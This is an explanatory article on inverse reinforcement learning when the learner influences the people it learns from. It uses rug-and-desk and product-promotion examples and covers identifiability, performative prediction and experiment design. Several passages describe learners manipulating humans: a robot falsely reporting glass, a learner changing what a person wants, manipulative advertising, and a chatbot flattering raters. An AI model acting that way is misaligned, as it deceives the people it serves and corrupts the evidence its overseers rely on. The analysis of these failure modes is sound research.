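# Inverse reinforcement learning when the learner influences the human

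## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and when is behaviour evidence about reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Economists do something similar when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that work on eliciting preferences mostly treats one decision at a time, while IRL deals with sequences of decisions.

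The practical reason for inverse reinforcement learning is that reward functions are hard to write. A machine could maximise any known formula for a polite reply or a safe grip in some way the programmer never intended. People who could not write the formula can often show what they want, or recognise it when they see it.

In the classical theory of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner (the AI system that infers the reward) only observes human behaviour. Many learners now also influence the people they learn from, which changes how much those people's behaviour reveals about their rewards.

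### A walk across a room

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a small grid that has a rug in it. In a simplified version, a person stands in a doorway and wants to reach a desk. The straight route crosses the rug and takes two steps, while the route around the rug takes four.

Each position in the room is a state, and each step is an action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for what to do in every state. Suppose a person gains 10 for reaching the desk and loses 1 for each step. A person who minds walking on the rug loses another 4 by doing so. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the person can expect from there onwards. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. In the general theory, actions can have uncertain results, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and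 1. The walk is short enough to ignore discounting for now.

| | Across the rug | Round the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Person who minds the rug | 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Person who does not | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

In reinforcement learning, the learner would be given one row of this table and find the better route, whereas in IRL it sees the route and has to infer the row. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, so a single walk round the rug would be enough to tell these two rows apart. Real people get distracted and sometimes take the worse route, so the learner needs a behaviour model, which is an assumed link from a person's reward to their choices that the learner then inverts.

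The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational. The probability of choosing option c from a set of options is

P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set and β is a rationality constant. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With β = 1, someone who minds the rug goes round it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88, and someone who does not mind goes round with probability 0.12. When a task has many steps, modellers usually apply the formula to each action separately and replace R(c) with the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards.

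### Judgements in place of demonstrations

Someone who reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one is also choosing from a set of options, a set of two. The standard model for such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))].

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the result.

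Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, uses this formula. Developers collect many such judgements, because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one. They then fit a reward model, choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, and train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or fragment of a word, and nothing marks one text as better than another. They therefore count RLHF as a form of IRL, along with direct preference optimisation, a variant that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model's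 own probabilities to fit the judgements.

Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of choice from different sets of options. A person who demonstrates a walk has implicitly chosen it from all the walks she could have taken, while a person who compares two walks chooses only between those two. If both walks end at the desk, the comparison carries no information about whether the person wants to reach the desk, but a demonstration does, because she could have gone elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to less obvious behaviour, such as switching a robot off instead of letting it carry on. The weakness is that the learner has to guess what else the person could have done, and a wrong guess can make its inference wrong.

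### How much one choice tells the learner

Suppose the learner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person prefers not to walk on the rug, and then sees the person go around it. How much should the learner change its estimate?

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is on one hypothesis than on the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, it measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.88 divided by 0.12, or about 7.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.85 to 1, a probability of 65%. A second walk round the rug, if it is an independent choice, multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 93%.

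How much the learner's belief changes depends on the behaviour model as well as on the walk. With β = 0.5, the person is more erratic, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.7, and the first walk raises the learner's probability only from 20% to 40%.

Now suppose a heavy chair on the rug blocks the way across, and the person again goes round. Anyone heading for the desk would have gone round, whatever they felt about rugs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the learner should stay at 20%, however many such walks it watches. Behaviour is evidence about reward only to the extent that different rewards would have produced different behaviour.

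The ratio can also be 1 when the person has a free choice. Another person might have no feelings about the rug but enjoy the view from a window on the longer route, and value it at 4. For this person the walk across is worth 8 and the walk round is worth 10. The gap is 2 in favour of going round, as it is for the person who minds the rug. The formula therefore gives both people the same probabilities, and no number of walks in this room will tell the two apart.

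### What unlimited observation leaves open

A reward function is identifiable from a source of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to determine it, except for differences that do not matter for its intended use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this by treating a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are indistinguishable from that source when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The intended use is another function, g, which might return the best policy for a given reward function. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

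The purpose of inferring a reward therefore has to be clear first. A developer who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver may not care whether the inferred reward is the driver's real one, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the driver is trying to achieve.

Many reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, or any other constant in a process that never ends, every policy is optimal, so no optimal behaviour can rule this reward out. Ng and Russell used a heuristic of preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. A Boltzmann model gives a more direct reason to reject the all-zero reward, because a person with nothing at stake would choose at random and would be very unlikely to go round the rug consistently.

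Adding a constant to the reward for every step is also harmless if the process never ends, because every policy then gains the same amount. But in a walk that stops at the desk, a bonus of 3 per step adds 6 to the short route and 12 to the long one, which is enough to make even the person who does not mind the rug take the long route.

Doubling every reward doesn't change the best route, so the learner can't infer the scale of the rewards from a perfectly optimal walker. It can infer the scale from a Boltzmann-rational walker if it knows β. With β = 1, an 88 to 12 split implies a reward gap of 2, while a gap of 4 would produce a split of about 98 to 2. Noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than noiseless ones, as Skalse and colleagues show. This result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form and on unlimited data. If β is unknown, the learner can't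 recover the scale, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, but this doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

The least obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Suppose the square by the window has potential 5 and every other square has 0. Stepping onto that square adds 5γ to the reward. Stepping off it on the next step subtracts 5, but discounting reduces that penalty to 5γ, so the two cancel. The same cancellation happens along any endless path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every path from there, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the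 best policy unless one assumes something more about the environment.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person determine the reward up to potential shaping and a change that moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks any two policies in the environment where the learner observed the person, so the remaining ambiguity matters very little there. Data from an optimal person are less informative, because at best they reveal which policies are optimal, and they usually leave the ranking of the others open. This is a problem if the learner cannot find an optimal policy and has to choose among mediocre ones.

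### Using the reward somewhere new

This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. If the rug is gone, the person who minded it will walk straight to the desk, while the person who likes the window will still go round. The learner could not tell them apart, so its prediction depends on what it happened to assume.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can do large damage. Suppose crossing the rug leaves a stain one time in ten. One person might lose 4 for every crossing, while another loses 40 for a stain and nothing otherwise. The average is −4 in both cases, so the two behave identically. A third reward function, which gives −904 for a stain and +96 for a clean crossing, also averages −4 and is equally consistent with the behaviour. But if the chance of a stain falls from 10% to 9%, the average under this third function jumps to +6, so crossing the rug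 is now rewarded. With larger numbers, an even smaller change could have the same effect. Potential shaping causes the same trouble when the discount factor changes, because the shaping terms cancel only for the γ that the learner assumed. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike, Skalse and Abate find that reward functions consistent with the same behaviour can be 1 apart in the new environment.

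This is a worst case, and a learner with a sensible preference for simple reward functions would never settle on −904 and +96. But only that preference would exclude them, because the behaviour doesn't. Ruling out rewards that depend on an action's result removes the stain problem, as Skalse and Abate note, but this fails if the person's true reward does depend on the result, as a penalty on the stain itself would. Demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also resolve much of the ambiguity (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

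These results also assume that the behaviour model is correct, which is never quite true for humans. The passive theory further assumes that the person would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did. In the formulas above, the probability of a choice depends on the person's reward, the person's rationality and the options in the room, but not on the learner's policy. The formulas therefore cannot represent the error a robot would make if it pushed the chair onto the rug and then treated the long walk as evidence of the person's taste.

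## How does the learner's influence make reward unidentifiable?

A passive learner inverts P(b | R), where b is what the person does and R is the person's reward function. A learner that affects the person, such as a robot that can push chairs around, has to invert P(b | R, π), the probability of the behaviour given both the reward and the learner's policy π. The learner influences the person whenever a change in π would change this probability, whether or not anyone designed it to. For example, shopping software that ranks products influences customers simply because some product has to come first.

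The learner can tell the person who minds the rug from the person who doesn't when the chair is against the wall, but not when it is on the rug. How much a learner could ever find out about these two people therefore depends partly on its own policy.

### Four routes of influence

Four kinds of influence each correspond to a part of the Boltzmann formula. The learner can change the person's options, which are the set the formula sums over. It can change the person's information, which matters because people act on what they expect an option to be worth. It can change what the person wants, which is R. It can also change how the person chooses or answers, which the formula represents only with β, although real people also follow defaults, get tired and agree out of politeness.

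| Route | What the robot does | What the person does | What a learner that ignores the influence infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a chair onto the rug | Goes round, having no other way | The person minds the rug |
| Information | Reports, wrongly, that there is glass on the rug | Goes round to avoid the glass | The person minds the rug |
| Wants | Praises the rug until the person comes to care about it | Goes round to protect the rug | The person minded the rug all along |
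| Way of choosing | Hurries the person, so that β falls from 1 to 0.5 | Goes round 73% of the time instead of 88%, despite minding the rug | The person minds the rug less, at a cost of 3 instead of 4 |

When the robot changes what the person wants, the learner is right about what the person wants now and wrong only about what they wanted before. Whether the earlier or the current wants should count is a separate problem.

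Chatbot training can involve several of these routes at once. In RLHF, the language model usually writes both answers that a rater compares, so it determines the rater's options. Its answers may also supply most of what the rater knows about the subject, and a flattering answer can change how carefully the rater judges.

Some of these mistakes also occur without influence from the learner. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, point out that a learner that wrongly assumes a person could have taken some action may conclude that the person strongly values not taking it. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that the person likes walking. If the learner is a phone assistant that displayed the wrong hours, the inference is just as bad, but the assistant has caused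 the error and will cause it again for everyone who asks.

### A promoted product

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers. A person repeatedly chooses between two products, A and B, on a site that the learner runs. She picks A with probability

P(choose A) = sigmoid(t + k·m),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Here t is her true preference for A over B, m is 1 when the learner promotes A and 0 when it doesn't, and k is the strength of the promotion. With m = 0 this is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, and t is the difference between their rewards.

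Suppose t = −1, so that she mildly prefers B, and k = 2. Without promotion she picks A 27% of the time. When the learner promotes A, the sum is +1 and she picks it 73% of the time. A learner that ignores promotion solves sigmoid(t) = 0.73 and gets t = +1, which has the wrong sign.

More data makes this learner more confident in its mistake. Each promoted choice adds an average of 0.46 to the log of the likelihood ratio for t = +1 over t = −1. After ten choices the total is about 4.6, so a learner that started at even odds now puts them at about 100 to 1 in favour of t = +1, the wrong answer. If the learner had left her alone, ten choices would have given it the same odds in favour of the right answer.

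A learner that has inferred that she likes A will probably keep promoting it, so m stays at 1. Even a learner that models the effect of promotion then can't recover t, because the probability of every choice it observes depends only on t + k. A sum of +1 fits a person who dislikes A but is swayed by promotion (t = −1, k = 2), one who likes A and ignores promotion (t = 1, k = 0), and one who likes A a lot but is put off by promotion (t = 3, k = −2).

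If the learner sometimes leaves A unpromoted, it can separate t from k. Her log-odds of choosing A, log(P(A)/P(B)), are t = −1 without promotion and t + k = +1 with it, so k = 2.

This calculation requires a record of when the learner promoted A, and it assumes that yesterday's promotion has no effect today. Suppose the learner promotes A every other day, and each promotion also adds 1 to her log-odds the next day. Her log-odds are then −1 + 1 = 0 on unpromoted days and −1 + 2 = +1 on promoted days. The learner concludes that t = 0 and k = 1, but the true values are t = −1 and k = 2. Adding yesterday's promotion to the model as another variable doesn't help on this schedule, because yesterday's promotion is always the opposite of today's. With a random schedule, the added variable would let the learner separate the two effects.

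### When the learner promotes to the people it expects to like A

Real systems rarely promote at random. Suppose half of the customers have t = +1 and half have t = −1. The learner can tell the groups apart by age, and it promotes A only to the group that likes A. With k = 2, the promoted group has log-odds of 3 and picks A 95% of the time, while the other group has log-odds of −1. Promotion now varies across the site, but nobody can tell from the records how much of the 3 comes from taste and how much from promotion. An analyst who assumed that both groups had the same taste would estimate the strength of promotion as 4, twice its true value.

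In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this. They consider a system that predicts an outcome for each person from that person's features, where the prediction then affects the outcome. For example, a lender's forecast of default affects the interest rate, which affects the chance of default. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, no amount of data can identify its effect on the outcome without further assumptions, because a model that attributes the whole outcome to the features fits the data equally well.

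Randomness in the prediction solves the problem, as long as someone records the predictions, but it is not always allowed. In lending, it would mean assigning interest rates at random, which, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, regulation does not currently permit. They also find ways to manage without randomness. If the system only gives a yes or no, an analyst can compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who are nearly alike but were treated differently. To extend the result to people far from the threshold, the analyst has to assume that the prediction's effect simply adds to the effect of the features. The site could use this method if it promoted A to everyone above a certain age.

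Recording the prediction isn't enough by itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used US census data about income to simulate such effects. They trained models on data from one predictor and tested them on data from another. When nothing in the data separated the prediction's effect from that of the features, adding the recorded prediction as an input made the models' test results worse.

### How strong promotion destroys information

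Even if the learner knows k exactly and accounts for it, which removes the wrong-sign error, promotion can still make her choices much less informative.

A standard measure of how much the learner learns from one choice is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the true hypothesis and its rival, in nats. When the true value is t = −1 and the rival is t = +1, an unpromoted choice provides 0.462 nats. A choice under a known promotion of strength k = 2 provides 0.273 nats, so the learner needs about 1.7 times as many choices. At k = 6, a choice provides about 0.0076 nats, and the learner needs about 61 times as many. Starting from even odds, the learner would need about seven unpromoted choices to reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 400 choices promoted at k = 6.

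This happens because the choice probabilities saturate. With k = 6, a person who dislikes A picks it 99.3% of the time and a person who likes it picks it 99.9% of the time. An acceptance therefore provides almost no information. Nearly all the evidence comes from the rare refusals, which are about seven times as common for the person who dislikes A. The chair on the rug is the limiting case, in which nobody ever refuses.

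Ignoring promotion and promoting too strongly are therefore different problems. A learner that ignores promotion gets a biased estimate of the reward, and a correct model of promotion would fix this immediately, while more data never will. A learner that has the correct model but promotes too strongly will eventually estimate the reward correctly, but it needs more data, and a better model won't reduce how much.

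Strong promotion also makes small errors in the behaviour model cause larger errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the person clicks B by accident one time in a hundred, whatever she wants, and the learner's model leaves this out. If her true t is 1, the learner infers t = 0.96 without promotion, which is nearly right. With k = 6, she clicks B 1.1% of the time instead of the 0.1% the model predicts. The learner sees log-odds of about 4.5, subtracts 6 and infers t = −1.5, mistaking a liking for a dislike.

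In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an adversary can choose small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Both cases can occur in the promotion example. If the learner is wrong only about k, its error about t while promoting A is exactly as large as its error about k. But if it is wrong about the probabilities, and promotion has pushed them close to 1, a tiny mistake can change the sign of its estimate of t.

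### Why a model can fit its own data and be wrong about reward

Checking the model's predictions against new choices may not catch such errors, because the new choices also depend on the learner. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. Its main tool is a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that will appear if someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every θ.

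One of their examples fits the shopping site well. Customers are of two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The site predicts that a customer will choose A with probability ½ + θX, and the prediction affects the choice, perhaps because the site gives A a better position for customers it predicts are likely to choose it. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is half the difference between the two types' probabilities of choosing A without any influence, and ε is the strength of the site's effect.

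Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. With θ = 0, customers of type +1 choose A 70% of the time, so the developer fits θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the figure to 75%, and the next fit is θ = 0.25. With repeated retraining, θ converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The model then correctly predicts that 76.7% of these customers will choose A.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces. It is perfect by any test on current data, but a developer who took its θ as an estimate of μ, the strength of the customers' own tastes, would overestimate μ by a third.

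Minimising error can also lead a developer to choose a miscalibrated model. A developer who accounted for the effect of deployment and minimised the squared error would choose θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.4. That model predicts that 90% of type +1 customers will choose A, but only 80% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179) because deploying it makes the customers easier to predict.

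A developer who kept the data from the early rounds of retraining, at θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, could work out that μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. But many developers train mostly on recent data, and once θ settles, the recent data contain no variation in θ to learn from. θ often settles. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model have small effects on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, no matter how deployment changes the data.

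The same loop occurs in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of this field, discusses models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the estimate. The opposite happens when a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges extra care that prevents it. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, even though the patient might have been readmitted without the extra care.

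Nobody can observe reward the way a hospital can observe deaths and readmissions. A choice is only evidence about it. If μ were 0.1 and ε were 0.625, the site's retraining would end at the same θ with the same fit, even though the customers' uninfluenced tastes would be half as strong.

Predictive accuracy is a weak test of an inferred reward even when the learner has no influence on the human. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors in how it models the person's planning might bring its accuracy below 99%. A developer who compared only accuracy would then choose the wrong reward.

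### Is it the taste or the susceptibility?

In the promotion example, the learner could find both t and k when m varied at random. But the conclusion that she prefers B depended on how the formula was written. If s = t + k, the log-odds t + k·m can also be written as s − k·(1 − m). The two versions are equal for every value of m, so they fit any record equally well. With t = −1 and k = 2, s is +1. In the original version she dislikes A and promotion distorts her choices, while in the rewritten one she likes A but tends to overlook it when the site doesn't promote it.

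Either story could be true of a real person. If A is a savings account and the promotion is an honest reminder, her choices with the promotion may be the better guide to what she wants. If the promotion is a countdown timer with a false deadline, her choices without it are probably the better guide. A full record of her choices with and without promotion can't show which story is true, because both predict exactly that record.

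Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy p(R). They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

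A theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Watching people in more environments doesn't help here, though it can resolve much of the ambiguity when the behaviour model is right.

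A natural reply is that nobody would believe in such a planner, and that a sensible learner would prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
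- The person wants to do exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing what she does. The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to a program that generates the behaviour, so it can't be much longer than the simplest explanation. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude them.

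By the same argument, if a sensible explanation (p, R) fits the behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does what p would do with the opposite reward. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so a learner that relies on simplicity has almost no reason to prefer what a person wants to its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate account of human bias would need many details, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is smaller for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a rational choice, so the observed policy alone may not determine those details.

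The simplicity results depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol 0. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short, but nobody has a full account of what makes a language reasonable. Still, a language designed to favour the right answer would just assume that answer from the start. They also consider measures that penalise slow programs, and find that these don't remove the problem.

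A learner could exclude the three absurd explanations by hand and lose nothing. But in the savings account example, the two remaining explanations are ones people actually give for each other's behaviour, so a rule against absurd explanations would exclude neither.

In this scheme, susceptibility to influence is part of the planner. The observed policy specifies what the person would do in every situation, including those where someone is manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then naively concludes that they really like what they bought. One explanation is that the customer is rational and her reward function assigns value to the product once she has seen the advertisement; another is that her reward function stays the same and the advertisement overrides it.

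One paper proposes that a learner's action overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores poorly on that function. This definition distinguishes an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, but only for someone who has already settled on her reward function. The paper also points out an odd consequence: because there is no natural baseline, a learner that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational would count as overriding her reward function too.

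### Assumptions that restore the inference

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody could learn from observation alone. A learner needs such assumptions too. For the shopping site, it would be sufficient to assume that unpromoted choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, that promotion adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and that t stays the same throughout. The learner can partly test the second assumption by promoting items at random and checking, for instance, whether two promotions have twice the effect of one, but this can't show whether the unpromoted choices, rather than the promoted ones, reflect what the person wants.

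Weaker assumptions are safer, but the learner finds out less. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with a person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last day. A learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the task. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never became confident that she didn't care. It avoided the mistake because Alice actually had the bias it allowed for.

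Another approach is to assume that people improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still discovering what she likes. They assume either that her average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero, or that her behaviour approaches a Boltzmann policy. Under either assumption, her early mistakes matter less over time. The assumption would fail for a customer whose site keeps promoting A, because nothing would necessarily correct the distortion.

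It can also fail because of a person's own biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and who, when they expect a good result, tend to perceive a disappointing one as good. Some of them settled permanently on an inferior option. After 1,000 rounds, the biased group's average loss was 17 times that of people who perceived the results correctly.

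For a simpler bias, Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't detect it. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and a person notices only half of the successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two people apart, and their accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. An observer who also saw the payoffs could distinguish them.

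Looking inside the person would provide another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, also called Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to lose to Bob, to flatter him, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether the decision used the cards or Bob's behaviour. Even then, the observer would be assuming that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

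## When does acting on the human make behaviour more informative?

A robot that can move furniture can hide a person's preferences by blocking a route, but it can also reveal them by rearranging the room. In the original room, the learner could not tell a person who minds walking on the rug from one who likes the view. If the robot rolls up the rug, the person who minds it takes the detour 12% of the time and the person who likes the view takes it 88% of the time, so observing a single walk gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 between the two explanations.

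For simplicity, suppose the person always takes the better route. Let c be what she loses by crossing the rug and w what she gains from the view. Crossing is worth 8 − c and going round is worth 6 + w, so if she goes round, the learner knows that c + w is at least 2. The robot then draws a curtain across the window. If she still goes round, c alone is at least 2. Next the robot rearranges the furniture so that the detour takes four more steps, and this time she crosses, so c is at most 6. Each version of the room adds an inequality, and only reward functions that satisfy all of them remain candidates.

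### Choosing what the person faces

Amin and Singh (2016) generalised this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine an experimenter who puts the same optimal agent into one environment after another, much as a psychologist puts a mouse into different mazes. The agent's reward depends only on its state.

No experiment can remove all the ambiguity, because rescaling all the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change what this agent does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless. They also set aside the all-zero reward, which no experiment can exclude. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another.

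An experimenter who can impose any dynamics can quickly remove this second ambiguity. The search begins with a knockout tournament to find the agent's best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or move to its partner, which shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, and each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

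The experimenter then measures each remaining state with lotteries, a technique economists have long used to measure utility. The agent can stay where it is for good, or take a gamble that ends in the worst state with probability α and in the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter finds this point for all the states in parallel by repeatedly halving the range of possible α. The number of environments needed for d states and an error of ε therefore grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 21 environments would be enough.

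Nobody can build such environments for a real person, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a limited set. Their greedy method repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of 100 layouts left an error of more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The greedy method had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. Most of the improvement therefore came simply from using different mazes, though only the random methods seemed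 to stop improving.

### When two environments are enough

A person who makes noisy choices can reveal her reward in fewer environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, which leads to choices of the Boltzmann form. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, then her reward must have the form

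f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight on randomness, v(s) is the value of state s to her, and the last term averages over the states the action may lead to. The learner can observe π but not v, and they prove that any choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour. With ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the ten missing numbers are the values of v.

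Now suppose the learner observes the same person in a second environment. The reward is the same, so subtracting one formula from the other removes it and leaves 40 equations in 20 unknown values, ten for each environment. If the environments differ enough in where the actions lead, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

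A different discount factor can also provide the contrast, because potential shaping cancels at only one value of γ. With the earlier potential of 5 on the square by the window, a false reward that fits her behaviour at γ = 0.9 adds 4.5 for stepping onto the square and subtracts 5 for leaving it. If she leaves on the next step, the penalty is discounted to 4.5 at γ = 0.9, which cancels the bonus, but to 2.5 at γ = 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 2. At γ = 0.5, the false reward would therefore lead her to make a detour to the square that her true reward would not. A learner can't easily make a person less patient, but it can give every step a chance of ending the task, which has the same effect on her calculations as a lower γ.

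Both results assume an experimenter who does not take part in the task and can set up environments purely to learn from them, whereas an assistant has to be useful while it learns.

### A partner that unlocks doors

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) puts the learner in the same environment as the human. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy. The human sees it and responds with her own policy, and the learner then observes either her whole policy or only the resulting path. If the learner's job is to unlock doors, committing to a policy amounts to designing a maze for the human. She does as well as she can in that maze, without trying to teach the learner anything.

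If she responds optimally, every response adds linear constraints on the reward, as the walks round the rug did. Write r for the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when both follow their policies, and let P_b be the same table when the human takes action b instead. Then for every action b,

(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

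The product (I − γP)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state, so the inequality means that her chosen action leads, on average, to states worth at least as much as those b leads to. The learner knows every term in the inequality except r. After several episodes, the candidates are the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints from those episodes.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for some learner policy, a single episode is enough to identify the human's reward up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. The result assumes that the human knows the learner's policy and responds optimally to it, and that the learner's policies can create any dynamics.

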